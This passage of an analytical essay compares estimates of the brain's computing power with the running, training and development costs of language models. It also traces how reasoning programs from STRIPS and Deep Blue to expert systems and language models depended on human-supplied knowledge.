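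Later chess programs supported part of this prediction. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) finds plausible the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" is enough to play chess much better than a person. Byrnes reasons that a neural network of under 50 million parameters can probably do it, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion connections between its nerve cells. So Deep Blue needed 3 million MIPS because of the method it used, and that figure is little evidence of how much computation Kasparov's brain did. But the newer programs learned from enormous numbers of games, which also took a lot of computation, and not from the insight into human thinking that McCarthy had in mind.

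### Computing power or knowledge?

Moravec also claimed more broadly in his 1998 paper that AI improves at the pace researchers get faster hardware. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had improved in the same way.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, suspected that Moravec's choice of examples was biased. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they saw those fields as limited by computing power. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed their slow progress on the vast amount of knowledge they had to encode. Faster computers would not necessarily help with those problems.

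Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what people do intelligently is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec said he hoped a large commercial robot industry would do the experiments and collect the data, but he did not say that faster hardware would speed this up.

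Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate requirement, and Moravec came close to admitting it in his answer. The exchange also makes clear that Moravec thought deliberate, step-by-step reasoning needed little computing power, but expected a machine with a person's common sense to need as much as a whole brain. If a language model that talks sensibly about everyday life turns out to need a great deal of computation, that is a problem for McCarthy's view and fits Moravec's quite well.

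Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if most of the researchers were fired and the rest were given supercomputers. Moravec worked through an example with 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that cost the same amount. If the price of computing halved every year, their machines would reach his brain estimate in year 20. Firing all but ten and spending the money on hardware would bring that forward to year 14, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. He did not expect hardware to be enough by itself, and conceded that if a few researchers were suddenly given 100 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore."

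### Modern estimates of the brain

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of how to simulate whole brains, doubted in the same 1998 commentaries that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is a flat, highly specialised sheet while the outer layer of the brain is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to scale up by number of nerve cells, and said this would raise Moravec's estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred. But he estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many cells as the retina, and multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives a total 10 to 100 times lower than Moravec's. Sandberg's other method, which counted signals between groups of cells, gave 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times higher than Moravec's estimate.

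Moravec answered that counting how often nerve cells switch is not a useful measure of computation, because the same amount of switching can do very different amounts of useful work. That was a fair point, but it also undermined the half of his 1976 argument that relied on switching.

The most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. His preferred method counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high figures gives 10^17. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software,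 and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

Moravec's rough estimate of 10^14 falls inside Carlsmith's main range, but Carlsmith gave the retina method less weight than his own. The retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adjusting to changes in light. Recent neural networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Depending on which retina figure he used and how he scaled it up, Carlsmith got anything from 10^12 to 10^20 for the brain. Estimates of the retina's volume also differ. One that Carlsmith cites would make the brain only about 4,000 times larger than the retina, which would lower Moravec's estimate for the brain to 4 × 10^12 operations per second.

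The high estimates may be too high because they are based on simulating the brain's machinery rather than doing the same tasks. Carlsmith illustrates this with a graphics chip, the Nvidia V100. Someone who did not know how it worked might multiply its 20 billion transistors by a billion clock ticks per second and conclude that imitating it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

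### When the hardware arrived

In 1976 Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy a trillion operations per second by 1986, which was well over a decade too early. In 2004 he described a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers at Virginia Tech that performed 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million, a record low price, or $600,000 per trillion.

His later forecasts were much better. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100 cost about $10,000. With short, less precise numbers, it delivers 10^14 FLOP per second, ten times what Moravec had expected for that money by 2020 or 2030. Byrnes gives 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second for the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600, or roughly $900 in 1998 money. So the processing power in Moravec's 1998 forecast became affordable early in the 2020s, much as he had predicted. This comparison makes his forecast look slightly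 more accurate than it was, because a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and a complete computer costs more than its graphics card.

Moravec also estimated that matching a brain would take 100 million megabytes of memory, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. The RTX 4090 graphics card has 24,000 megabytes, about 4,000 times less. If his memory estimate is right, affordable hardware for a human-level machine does not exist yet.

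### Could a 1-MIPS machine think?

McCarthy still held this view in 2007, when he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them." His claim can't be tested directly because nobody has written such a program, but it is possible to work out how the closest existing programs would run on those computers.

A small language model with a billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) needs about 2 billion operations per token, at two operations per parameter. A 1-MIPS computer would take 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, to produce each token, and about seven hours to produce a ten-word sentence. It would have to be 6,000 times faster to keep up with ordinary speech, at around three tokens a second. And a model this small is far from human-level intelligence.

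Those times leave out memory. The PDP-10 that Moravec described in 1976 had about 1.2 megabytes of memory, while a billion parameters need about 1,000 megabytes at one byte each. The computer would have to read the model from disk again for every token, which would take another 20 minutes each time at the speed Moravec gave for its disk channel.

So no known method comes close to proving McCarthy right about the machines of the 1970s. His view that new ideas were needed has held up better. Most of the ideas behind modern image recognition did not exist yet, so in 1976 a much faster computer would have had no good program to run. There may still be a way to think that needs far less computation, as there was for chess.

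Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further than McCarthy. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though he thought this might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knew of no written justification for these claims, and he cites an objection to the first, that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations for every point of every image, which is more than a 286 can do. At Moravec's rate of ten images a second of a million points each, even one instruction per point comes to 10 MIPS. Byrnes also doubted that the 16 megabytes a 286 can address are enough to hold what a person knows.

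Byrnes thought there was a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of 2023, with an RTX 4090, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people know how to build one. He considers 10^14 FLOP per second a generous upper limit on the computing power needed, because imitating something in every detail takes far more computing power than imitating it roughly. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to reproduce a 3-megahertz games console from 1990 exactly, while rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

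Memory is the weaker part of his case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. The new limit is more than the card can hold, but Byrnes did not change his overall odds. He thought that if he was badly wrong, it would most likely be because researchers would miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more computation.

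## What machine reasoning costs in computing power

People who call machine reasoning cheap or expensive can mean at least four different quantities. When McCarthy and Yudkowsky said that an old computer could be intelligent, they meant the computing power that an ideal program would need. A law firm that wants to use an AI system, however, has to pay for the programs that exist.

The *least sufficient computation* is the smallest amount the best possible program would need to do a task, whether or not anyone has written that program. *Running compute* is the computation used each time an existing model runs, and *training compute* is the computation used once to produce it. The *development cost* is everything the developer spent to produce the model, including on failed experiments and models it never released.

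A short formula shows how these combine in the cost of one answer:

cost per use = D/N + r

Here *D* is the development cost, including the final training run, *N* is the number of times people use the model, and *r* is the running cost of one use. A company that spends $1 billion developing a model and sells 10 billion answers has to add 10 cents to the price of each to recover its money. If it sells only a million answers, it has to add $1,000. The running cost per answer does not shrink as use grows, because every answer takes its own computation, and *r* cannot fall below the cost of the least sufficient computation.

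### What one answer takes

A language model does about two FLOP per active parameter to produce one token. The leading companies keep the size of their models secret, so outsiders have to estimate the total. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates it for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Epoch AI thought GPT-4o had between 100 and 400 billion parameters. It took the highest figure and assumed that the model used a quarter of them for any one token, which makes 100 billion active parameters. On these assumptions, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and a 500-token reply, about a page, takes 10^14.

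By Carlsmith's figure of 10 billion FLOP per photograph for ResNet-152, writing one token takes as much arithmetic as recognising objects in 20 photographs. If the computing claim were right, we would expect the reverse. This is only weak evidence against Moravec, though, because naming the object in a still picture is a small part of what eyes and brains do.

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. At the same model size, 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) take 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A brain would do that much computation in two seconds if it runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, the rate Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain's abilities. A person needs nearly an hour to speak 10,000 tokens, and in that time the brain would do about 1,700 times as much computation as the model, or 17 times as much at 10^13 FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's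 main range.

Different assumptions could change this result. A brain also sees, hears and keeps the body upright during that hour, so only part of its work goes into the talk. The model may be smaller or larger than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, while a model with a trillion would need 20 seconds of brain time instead of two. The figures also leave out the computation needed to read the input. Epoch estimated that a typical question used 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, but about 2.5 if the user attached a 10,000-token document, and almost 40 with 100,000 tokens.

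Counting FLOP also leaves out the time chips spend fetching parameters from memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so it could do the arithmetic for one GPT-4o token in about 0.0001 seconds. But it reads only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory, so fetching 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes about 0.03 seconds, 300 times as long. The model is too big for one chip, but splitting it among several doesn't change the ratio. If a chip served only one person, its arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time.

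Operators get round this by answering many people at once, so that they use each parameter for everybody while it is loaded. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the best number of simultaneous requests as

b* = p × C / (2 × B)

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* the chip's speed in FLOP per second and *B* the number of bytes it reads per second. For the H100 this comes to about 300. With fewer requests the cost of each token rises, and with more, everybody waits longer and nobody saves money.

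Epoch assumed that chips running models reach about 10% of their top speed in practice. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer occupies one H100 for 20 seconds. Renting the chip costs around $2 an hour, so the answer costs about one cent. An ordinary piece of machine reasoning is therefore cheap to run, and it also takes little computing power compared with a brain.

### Longer reasoning

A model that works longer on a problem needs more computing power each time someone uses it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that AI progress had come to depend on this extra computing power. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes and responds to his argument.

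Ord started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a difficult math contest for American high-school students. When o1 used 100 times as much running compute, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI gave it 100 times as much training by reward, its score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reward training raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in running compute, so matching the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reward training. Ord concluded that reward training helps mainly by letting models make good use of working for longer. In the formula, the computing power needed for progress therefore goes into *r*, where a company cannot spread it over more customers.

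In its reply, Epoch accepts that models gain a great deal from working for longer but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points without a scale. Training methods have also improved since o1. In one smaller experiment, changing the training method more than doubled the improvement from additional reward training.

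The reply's better argument is that the cost of a given ability falls over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

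Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the price of those tokens. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of three to 18. Both trends can occur together. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much as before.

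Ord's worry seems to apply to some kinds of reasoning more than others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models improved 48% faster before the researchers adjusted for price than after, so higher spending accounted for a good part of the gain. On AIME and a programming test, the difference was 14% or less. These comparisons use only five to seven record-holding models per test, and there were too few programming prices to rule out that the price of reaching a given score stayed the same or rose.

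Prices fall for reasons other than better programs, so Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so sellers have little room for profit. The price of reaching a fixed score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Hardware improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about three, their estimate of how much researchers reduced the computation needed for the same result each year. For models that only their owners can sell, some of the fall in price came from competition.

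Estimates of the price decline vary widely because researchers hold different things constant. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of reaching a given score fell by nine to 900 times a year, including 40 times a year for matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions. That analysis used the price per token and did not account for newer models writing many more tokens. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year, without adjusting for improvements in the models. The range of five to ten times a year is more useful because it covers everything a model writes to reach a score. It may still be too high for real work, since companies often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, and these small models do better on tests than on other tasks.

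### The price of a single result

Some individual results have been expensive. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle in 2024 to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method of proving who sent a message). In July 2026 HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The attack in effect halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It exploits a symmetry that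 experts had not noticed in two years of reviewing the scheme. The one researcher involved was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised the model on how to organise its work.

In Moravec's 1998 example, $100,000 paid one researcher for a year. By that standard, two and a half days of machine work for the same sum looks cheap. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer's commentary, points out that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack extends tools specialists already knew, so the $100,000 paid for a thorough search with existing methods and may be a poor guide to the cost of a new idea.

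Anthropic's second result cost about the same. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. It wrote a billion tokens in the process. If Mythos Preview were the size Epoch assumed for GPT-4o, writing them would have taken 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform in about two days. The real total is probably much larger, because Mythos Preview is newer and probably bigger than GPT-4o and also had to read what it and its copies had written. The researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. They could check the HAWK attack more easily because its code runs from start to finish.

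Both prices are for successful attempts. If only one attempt in five at this level succeeds, each success costs $500,000 once the failures are included. Anthropic does not give a success rate, but it says the model's first runs on AES found nothing, partly because the model had concluded that improvement was impossible.

### Training compute and a human lifetime

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run took 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost about $490 million. Those figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. For some other models, Epoch AI had so little information that it inferred training compute from test scores, so using those entries to show that better scores need more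 training is partly circular.

Figures for 2026 are less certain. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a July overview for Epoch, gives around 10^26 FLOP for training recent leading models. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 for one 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5". This is an outsider's estimate, but a run of that size would not be surprising, since Epoch found that training compute for the leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 5 was already in training in May 2026, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026).

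In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that a person's brain does 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second while it learns. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain does 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP by age 30. Training Grok 4 took 50 to 5,000 times as much. The table uses the middle of Erdil's range and, for tokens, Epoch's assumption of 100 billion active parameters.

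| Computation | FLOP | Time for a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one token | 2 × 10^11 | 0.0002 seconds |
| Writing a page (500 tokens) | 10^14 | 0.1 seconds |
| Writing a billion tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Living to age 30 | 10^24 | about 30 years |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years |

Erdil's figure leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a neural network starts training with random weights. Erdil argues that the omission matters less than it seems, because genes cannot carry much of what a brain knows. He compares the brain to a network with 100 trillion parameters, which would take up 100 million megabytes, the same as Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than 1,000 megabytes. So evolution can have specified the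 brain's general design, its way of learning and some instincts, but a person has to learn the strengths of the individual connections.

If Erdil is right, one lifetime should be compared with one training run, and evolution with the search for a good design that comes before it. Evolution may still have taken an enormous amount of computation, since a short set of instructions can be very hard to find. A comparison of the total computation used in development has to include it.

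The lifetime estimate also leaves out culture. It counts the computation in the brain of a 30-year-old who can do calculus, but not in the brains of the people who invented calculus. Language models also benefit from other people's work, because they learn from text that people wrote, so the omission makes both humans and models appear to need less computation than they do. Models get much more of this help, though. Erdil notes that they train on far more data than a person ever sees, and he concludes that the brain must learn by better methods, since otherwise machines with so much more data and computation would already have been superhuman.

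Copying a trained model takes almost no computation, so every copy can share one training run, whereas each new person has to spend 30 years learning. At Erdil's highest estimate of the brain's computation, Grok 4 would have to do the work of 50 adults before its training used less computation per worker than human learning does. At his lowest estimate, it would have to do the work of 5,000. A model that could replace adults would pass either number quickly. Training therefore takes far more computation than educating one person, but might take less than educating a large workforce.

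At first, little training compute went specifically into reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much computation on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on all later training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make reward training much more effective. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch thinks this is why OpenAI could make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller final training run.

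This fits what Moravec told Hanson in 1998, that conscious reasoning is a thin layer on top of a large mass of unconscious knowledge. The models needed a huge amount of computation to absorb what people have written, and comparatively little more to reason with it step by step. The pattern may not last. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase reward training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon take up much of the training budget.

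The meaning of "training compute" is uncertain. Epoch asks whether, when a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's total should include the computation used to produce the large one. If it should, some of the models that seem to have needed the least computation needed far more.

### The whole development cost

Developers spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went into the final training of models it released. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training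 data and unreleased models. The companies' R&D computing bills were therefore roughly four to ten times the cost of their final runs, not counting staff or data.

The three percentages are rough. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of many of the runs, and they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments often leave chips idle, so they probably made up a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

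Researchers use these experiments to find methods that work, as Moravec expected faster machines to let them do. The experiments also add to the cost of being first, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which methods work can copy a result for a fraction of that cost. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

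Epoch AI reports a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. ChatGPT's users sent about a billion messages a day early that year, or 365 billion a year, which makes *D/N* about 2.5 cents per message. That is a little too high, because use grew and OpenAI's other products share the cost. A page-long reply from GPT-4o needs about one second of H100 time, which rents for 0.06 cents, so development accounts for nearly all the cost of a short chat.

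Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and running models for customers. Long reasoning, long documents and programs that call the models repeatedly must therefore use far more of the computing for running models than short chats do. Research took the larger share at Anthropic, where Epoch AI cites reports that training accounted for $4.1 billion of about $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025.

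Total spending on computing is still rising. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Only a few organisations can pay for development on this scale, and by total spending machine reasoning is one of the most expensive technologies ever built. Each use costs little because a very large number of people share the expense.

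### The least computation that could suffice

Nobody knows the least computation that reasoning needs, but every working program sets an upper limit. If a model solves a problem with 2 × 10^15 FLOP, the problem needs no more than that. Gundlach and colleagues found that researchers cut the computation needed for a given score about threefold a year, so this limit fell nearly sixfold during the 19 months they studied.

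Some kinds of reasoning require far less computation than language models use. Computers of the 1950s could multiply two ten-digit numbers, and a modern processor does it in a few instructions. A language model that writes out the multiplication in 50 tokens uses about 10^13 FLOP at GPT-4o's assumed size, which is trillions of times more than necessary. Like the people Moravec compared with adding machines, language models do arithmetic with equipment suited to other things. Developers therefore often let a model write and run a short program instead of calculating in text.

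Arithmetic, algebra and chess are closed domains, meaning that somebody can write down all their rules. The methods that handle them with little computation depend on this. Reasoning in an open domain, such as advising a client or running a company, requires a great many facts that nobody can list in advance, and large language models are the only programs that do it well. The computing power they use is an upper limit on what common-sense reasoning requires, but the minimum could be far lower, because the first programs to do something are seldom the most efficient.

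In its reply to Ord, Epoch says it expects that a model below some number of parameters will be too small to handle a wide range of long tasks, however its developers train it. A model has to store its knowledge, and improvements in arithmetic don't change that. If Epoch is right, memory will limit how far the computing requirements of general reasoning can fall. Memory was also the weakest point in Byrnes's case that a gaming computer could run a human-level mind.

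## What people supply: rules, text and ways to check answers

A reasoning program needs knowledge as well as computation, and people have to supply it. This takes far less work in a closed domain such as chess than in an open one such as running a company. The complete rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine which moves are legal and who has won, and nothing off the board matters. The right decision for a company might depend on a rival's prices, a flooded warehouse or an engineer who is about to resign.

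The programs that made reasoning look easy worked in closed domains. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that Moravec praised programs like STRIPS when he explained the paradox in *Mind Children*. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote STRIPS around 1970 at the Stanford Research Institute to plan the actions of Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room.

### Stacking blocks

Lecturers usually explain STRIPS with toy blocks and a mechanical hand that can hold one block at a time. *Planning* (Bacchus and Lesperance, 2011) lists four actions: picking a block up off the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and taking it off. People write each action as three lists: what has to be true beforehand, what becomes true, and what stops being true. To stack b on c, for example, the hand must be holding b and c must be clear, with nothing on top. Afterwards b is on c,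 the hand is empty and b is clear. The hand is no longer holding b, and c is no longer clear.

A typical problem, from course notes at UMBC, a university in Maryland, starts with blocks a, b and c on the table. The goal is to build a tower with a on b and b on c.

1. The program takes one part of the goal, b on c, and looks for an action that would make it true. Only stacking b on c would.
2. That action requires c to be clear, which it is, and the hand to be holding b, which it isn't. Holding b becomes a new goal.
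3. Picking up b would achieve it. This requires b to be clear and on the table and the hand to be empty. All three facts are on the program's list, so it crosses them off and adds "holding b".
4. The program can now stack b on c and update the list again.
5. It deals with a on b in the same way, by picking up a and stacking it on b.

The four-action plan works because of two assumptions. The first, the closed-world assumption, is that anything missing from the list is false, so there can be no unmentioned fourth block. The second is that an action changes only what its lists mention. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this second assumption in *STRIPS* (1970) because an earlier planner, which relied on logic alone, might have to prove after every move that no other object had moved.

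A real room does not meet these assumptions. Fikes and Nilsson recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) that when Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from what the planner had predicted. They had to add a second program that compared the result with the prediction after each step and decided whether to carry on, repeat a step or plan again. The planner could also produce plans that Shakey could not carry out. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) gave it the task of turning on a light switch high on a wall. In 113 seconds it produced a six-step plan that involved pushing a box to the wall and climbing on it, but Shakey could not climb boxes or turn on switches.

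Even in a closed domain, planning can take a lot of computation. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, but nine can form about 4.6 million. Bacchus and Lesperance report that a plain search for a way to rearrange nine blocks takes thousands of seconds. Dyer, in *Planning*, describes a three-block problem in which c starts on top of a, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. Whichever half of the tower the program builds first, it has to take that half apart to build the other.

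Calculus and logic also suited computers because a few rules covered everything. Slagle's *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* describes the calculus program that Minsky later used as an example. It solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT examinations, taking two minutes each on average. The 1956 logic program proved 38 of the 52 theorems that its makers took from a famous logic textbook. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a question about three short equations that the logician Alfred Tarski had failed to answer. Beeson reports in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that EQP ran for eight days and found a fifteen-line proof. He stresses that solving the problem doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean, because the equations determine which steps are permitted.

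### Forty years of chess

Chess has simple rules, but computers took much longer to master it than the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted. In 1956 he said that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, and Beeson notes that it took forty. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, an MIT program from 1962 could examine 1,100 positions a second. By 1997 the Deep Blue computer could examine 200 million.

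A program of this kind tries each legal move, each reply and so on to a certain depth, then scores each final position. It chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays as well as possible. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking twelve moves ahead (six by each side) means examining 35^12, or about 3 × 10^18, sequences. But once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies, which at best cuts the number to about twice 35^6, or 4 billion. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Garry Kasparov, or about 23 billion in three minutes. That was enough to look about twelve moves ahead in every line and further in promising ones.

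The scores depended on human knowledge. Deep Blue's chips checked each position for more than 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces or an exposed king, and people had to decide how much each one mattered. Chess players know that a draw is much more likely when the two sides' bishops are on squares of opposite colours, but an earlier version of the machine could not recognise this feature. Its designers had to add a software patch that slowed the whole system.

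Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by 4 to 2. Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was already good enough and spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch improving the scoring. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge from August 1996. According to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, three more grandmasters supplied the machine's library of openings. Deep Blue also drew on 700,000 grandmaster games and on databases of endgames with few pieces left. It won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. IBM credits brute-force computing power, but the team had both rewritten the scoring and more than doubled the number of chess chips, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered more.

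Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without help from grandmasters. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising in a given position and who would win. It began by playing almost at random against itself. During each game, a search based on the network's estimates chose the moves, and training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final result. David Silver and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

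AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, some 2,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, but it did far more arithmetic on each one. Its four chips could together perform up to about 370 trillion simple operations a second, over 100 times the speed at which Moravec rated Deep Blue. So chess computers came to need less human advice and more computation.

Self-play still depended on a program that could apply the rules instantly and without error to determine which moves were legal and who had won. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, learned to predict what would follow from each move, so it could plan without being given the rules. But a program that followed the rules still determined the result of every practice game.

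### Writing down the everyday world

Medicine and business have no such referee, and for decades researchers tried to write the necessary knowledge down. They had some success with expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that engineers collected by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s but never adopted by hospitals, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules. In a 1979 test on meningitis cases, evaluators approved 65% of its choices, a higher share than for any of five Stanford specialists. But a doctor first had to examine the patient and answer MYCIN's questions, which turned an open-ended problem into a well-defined one.

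Rules also took a lot of work to maintain. The computer company Digital Equipment used an expert system, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers had to revise about half of them every year as products changed.

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down as logical statements. His staff eventually entered tens of millions of them, but Cyc never achieved the general understanding he hoped for. Everyday statements have too many exceptions. For example, birds fly, but penguins, chicks, birds with broken wings and dead birds do not. Logical deduction depends on every premise being true, so one overlooked exception can make a whole chain of deductions false.

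IBM's Watson used text as well as rules. In 2011 it beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* by searching millions of documents for possible answers and weighing the evidence for each. Its designers could tune it on tens of thousands of past questions with known answers. IBM then applied the name and some of the methods to cancer treatment, which had no comparable set of known answers. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that it never used on patients, according to a university audit. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. The developers had trained the system largely on a small number of invented patients. *AI as Normal Technology* cites Watson as a typical reasoning system that did well in a narrow demonstration and badly outside it.

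### Learning from what people wrote

Language models made much of this work unnecessary. No engineer has to tell a model that penguins don't fly, because the model is trained to predict the next word in billions of passages, some about penguins, and it predicts better if its parameters capture what penguins usually do. Exceptions cause less trouble than they did for Cyc because the model learns what is likely, not what is always true.

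The knowledge still came from people, who had been writing it down for centuries for other reasons. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take someone reading eight hours a day about 250,000 years to read. In 2025, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. Even at very low wages, the text would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models.

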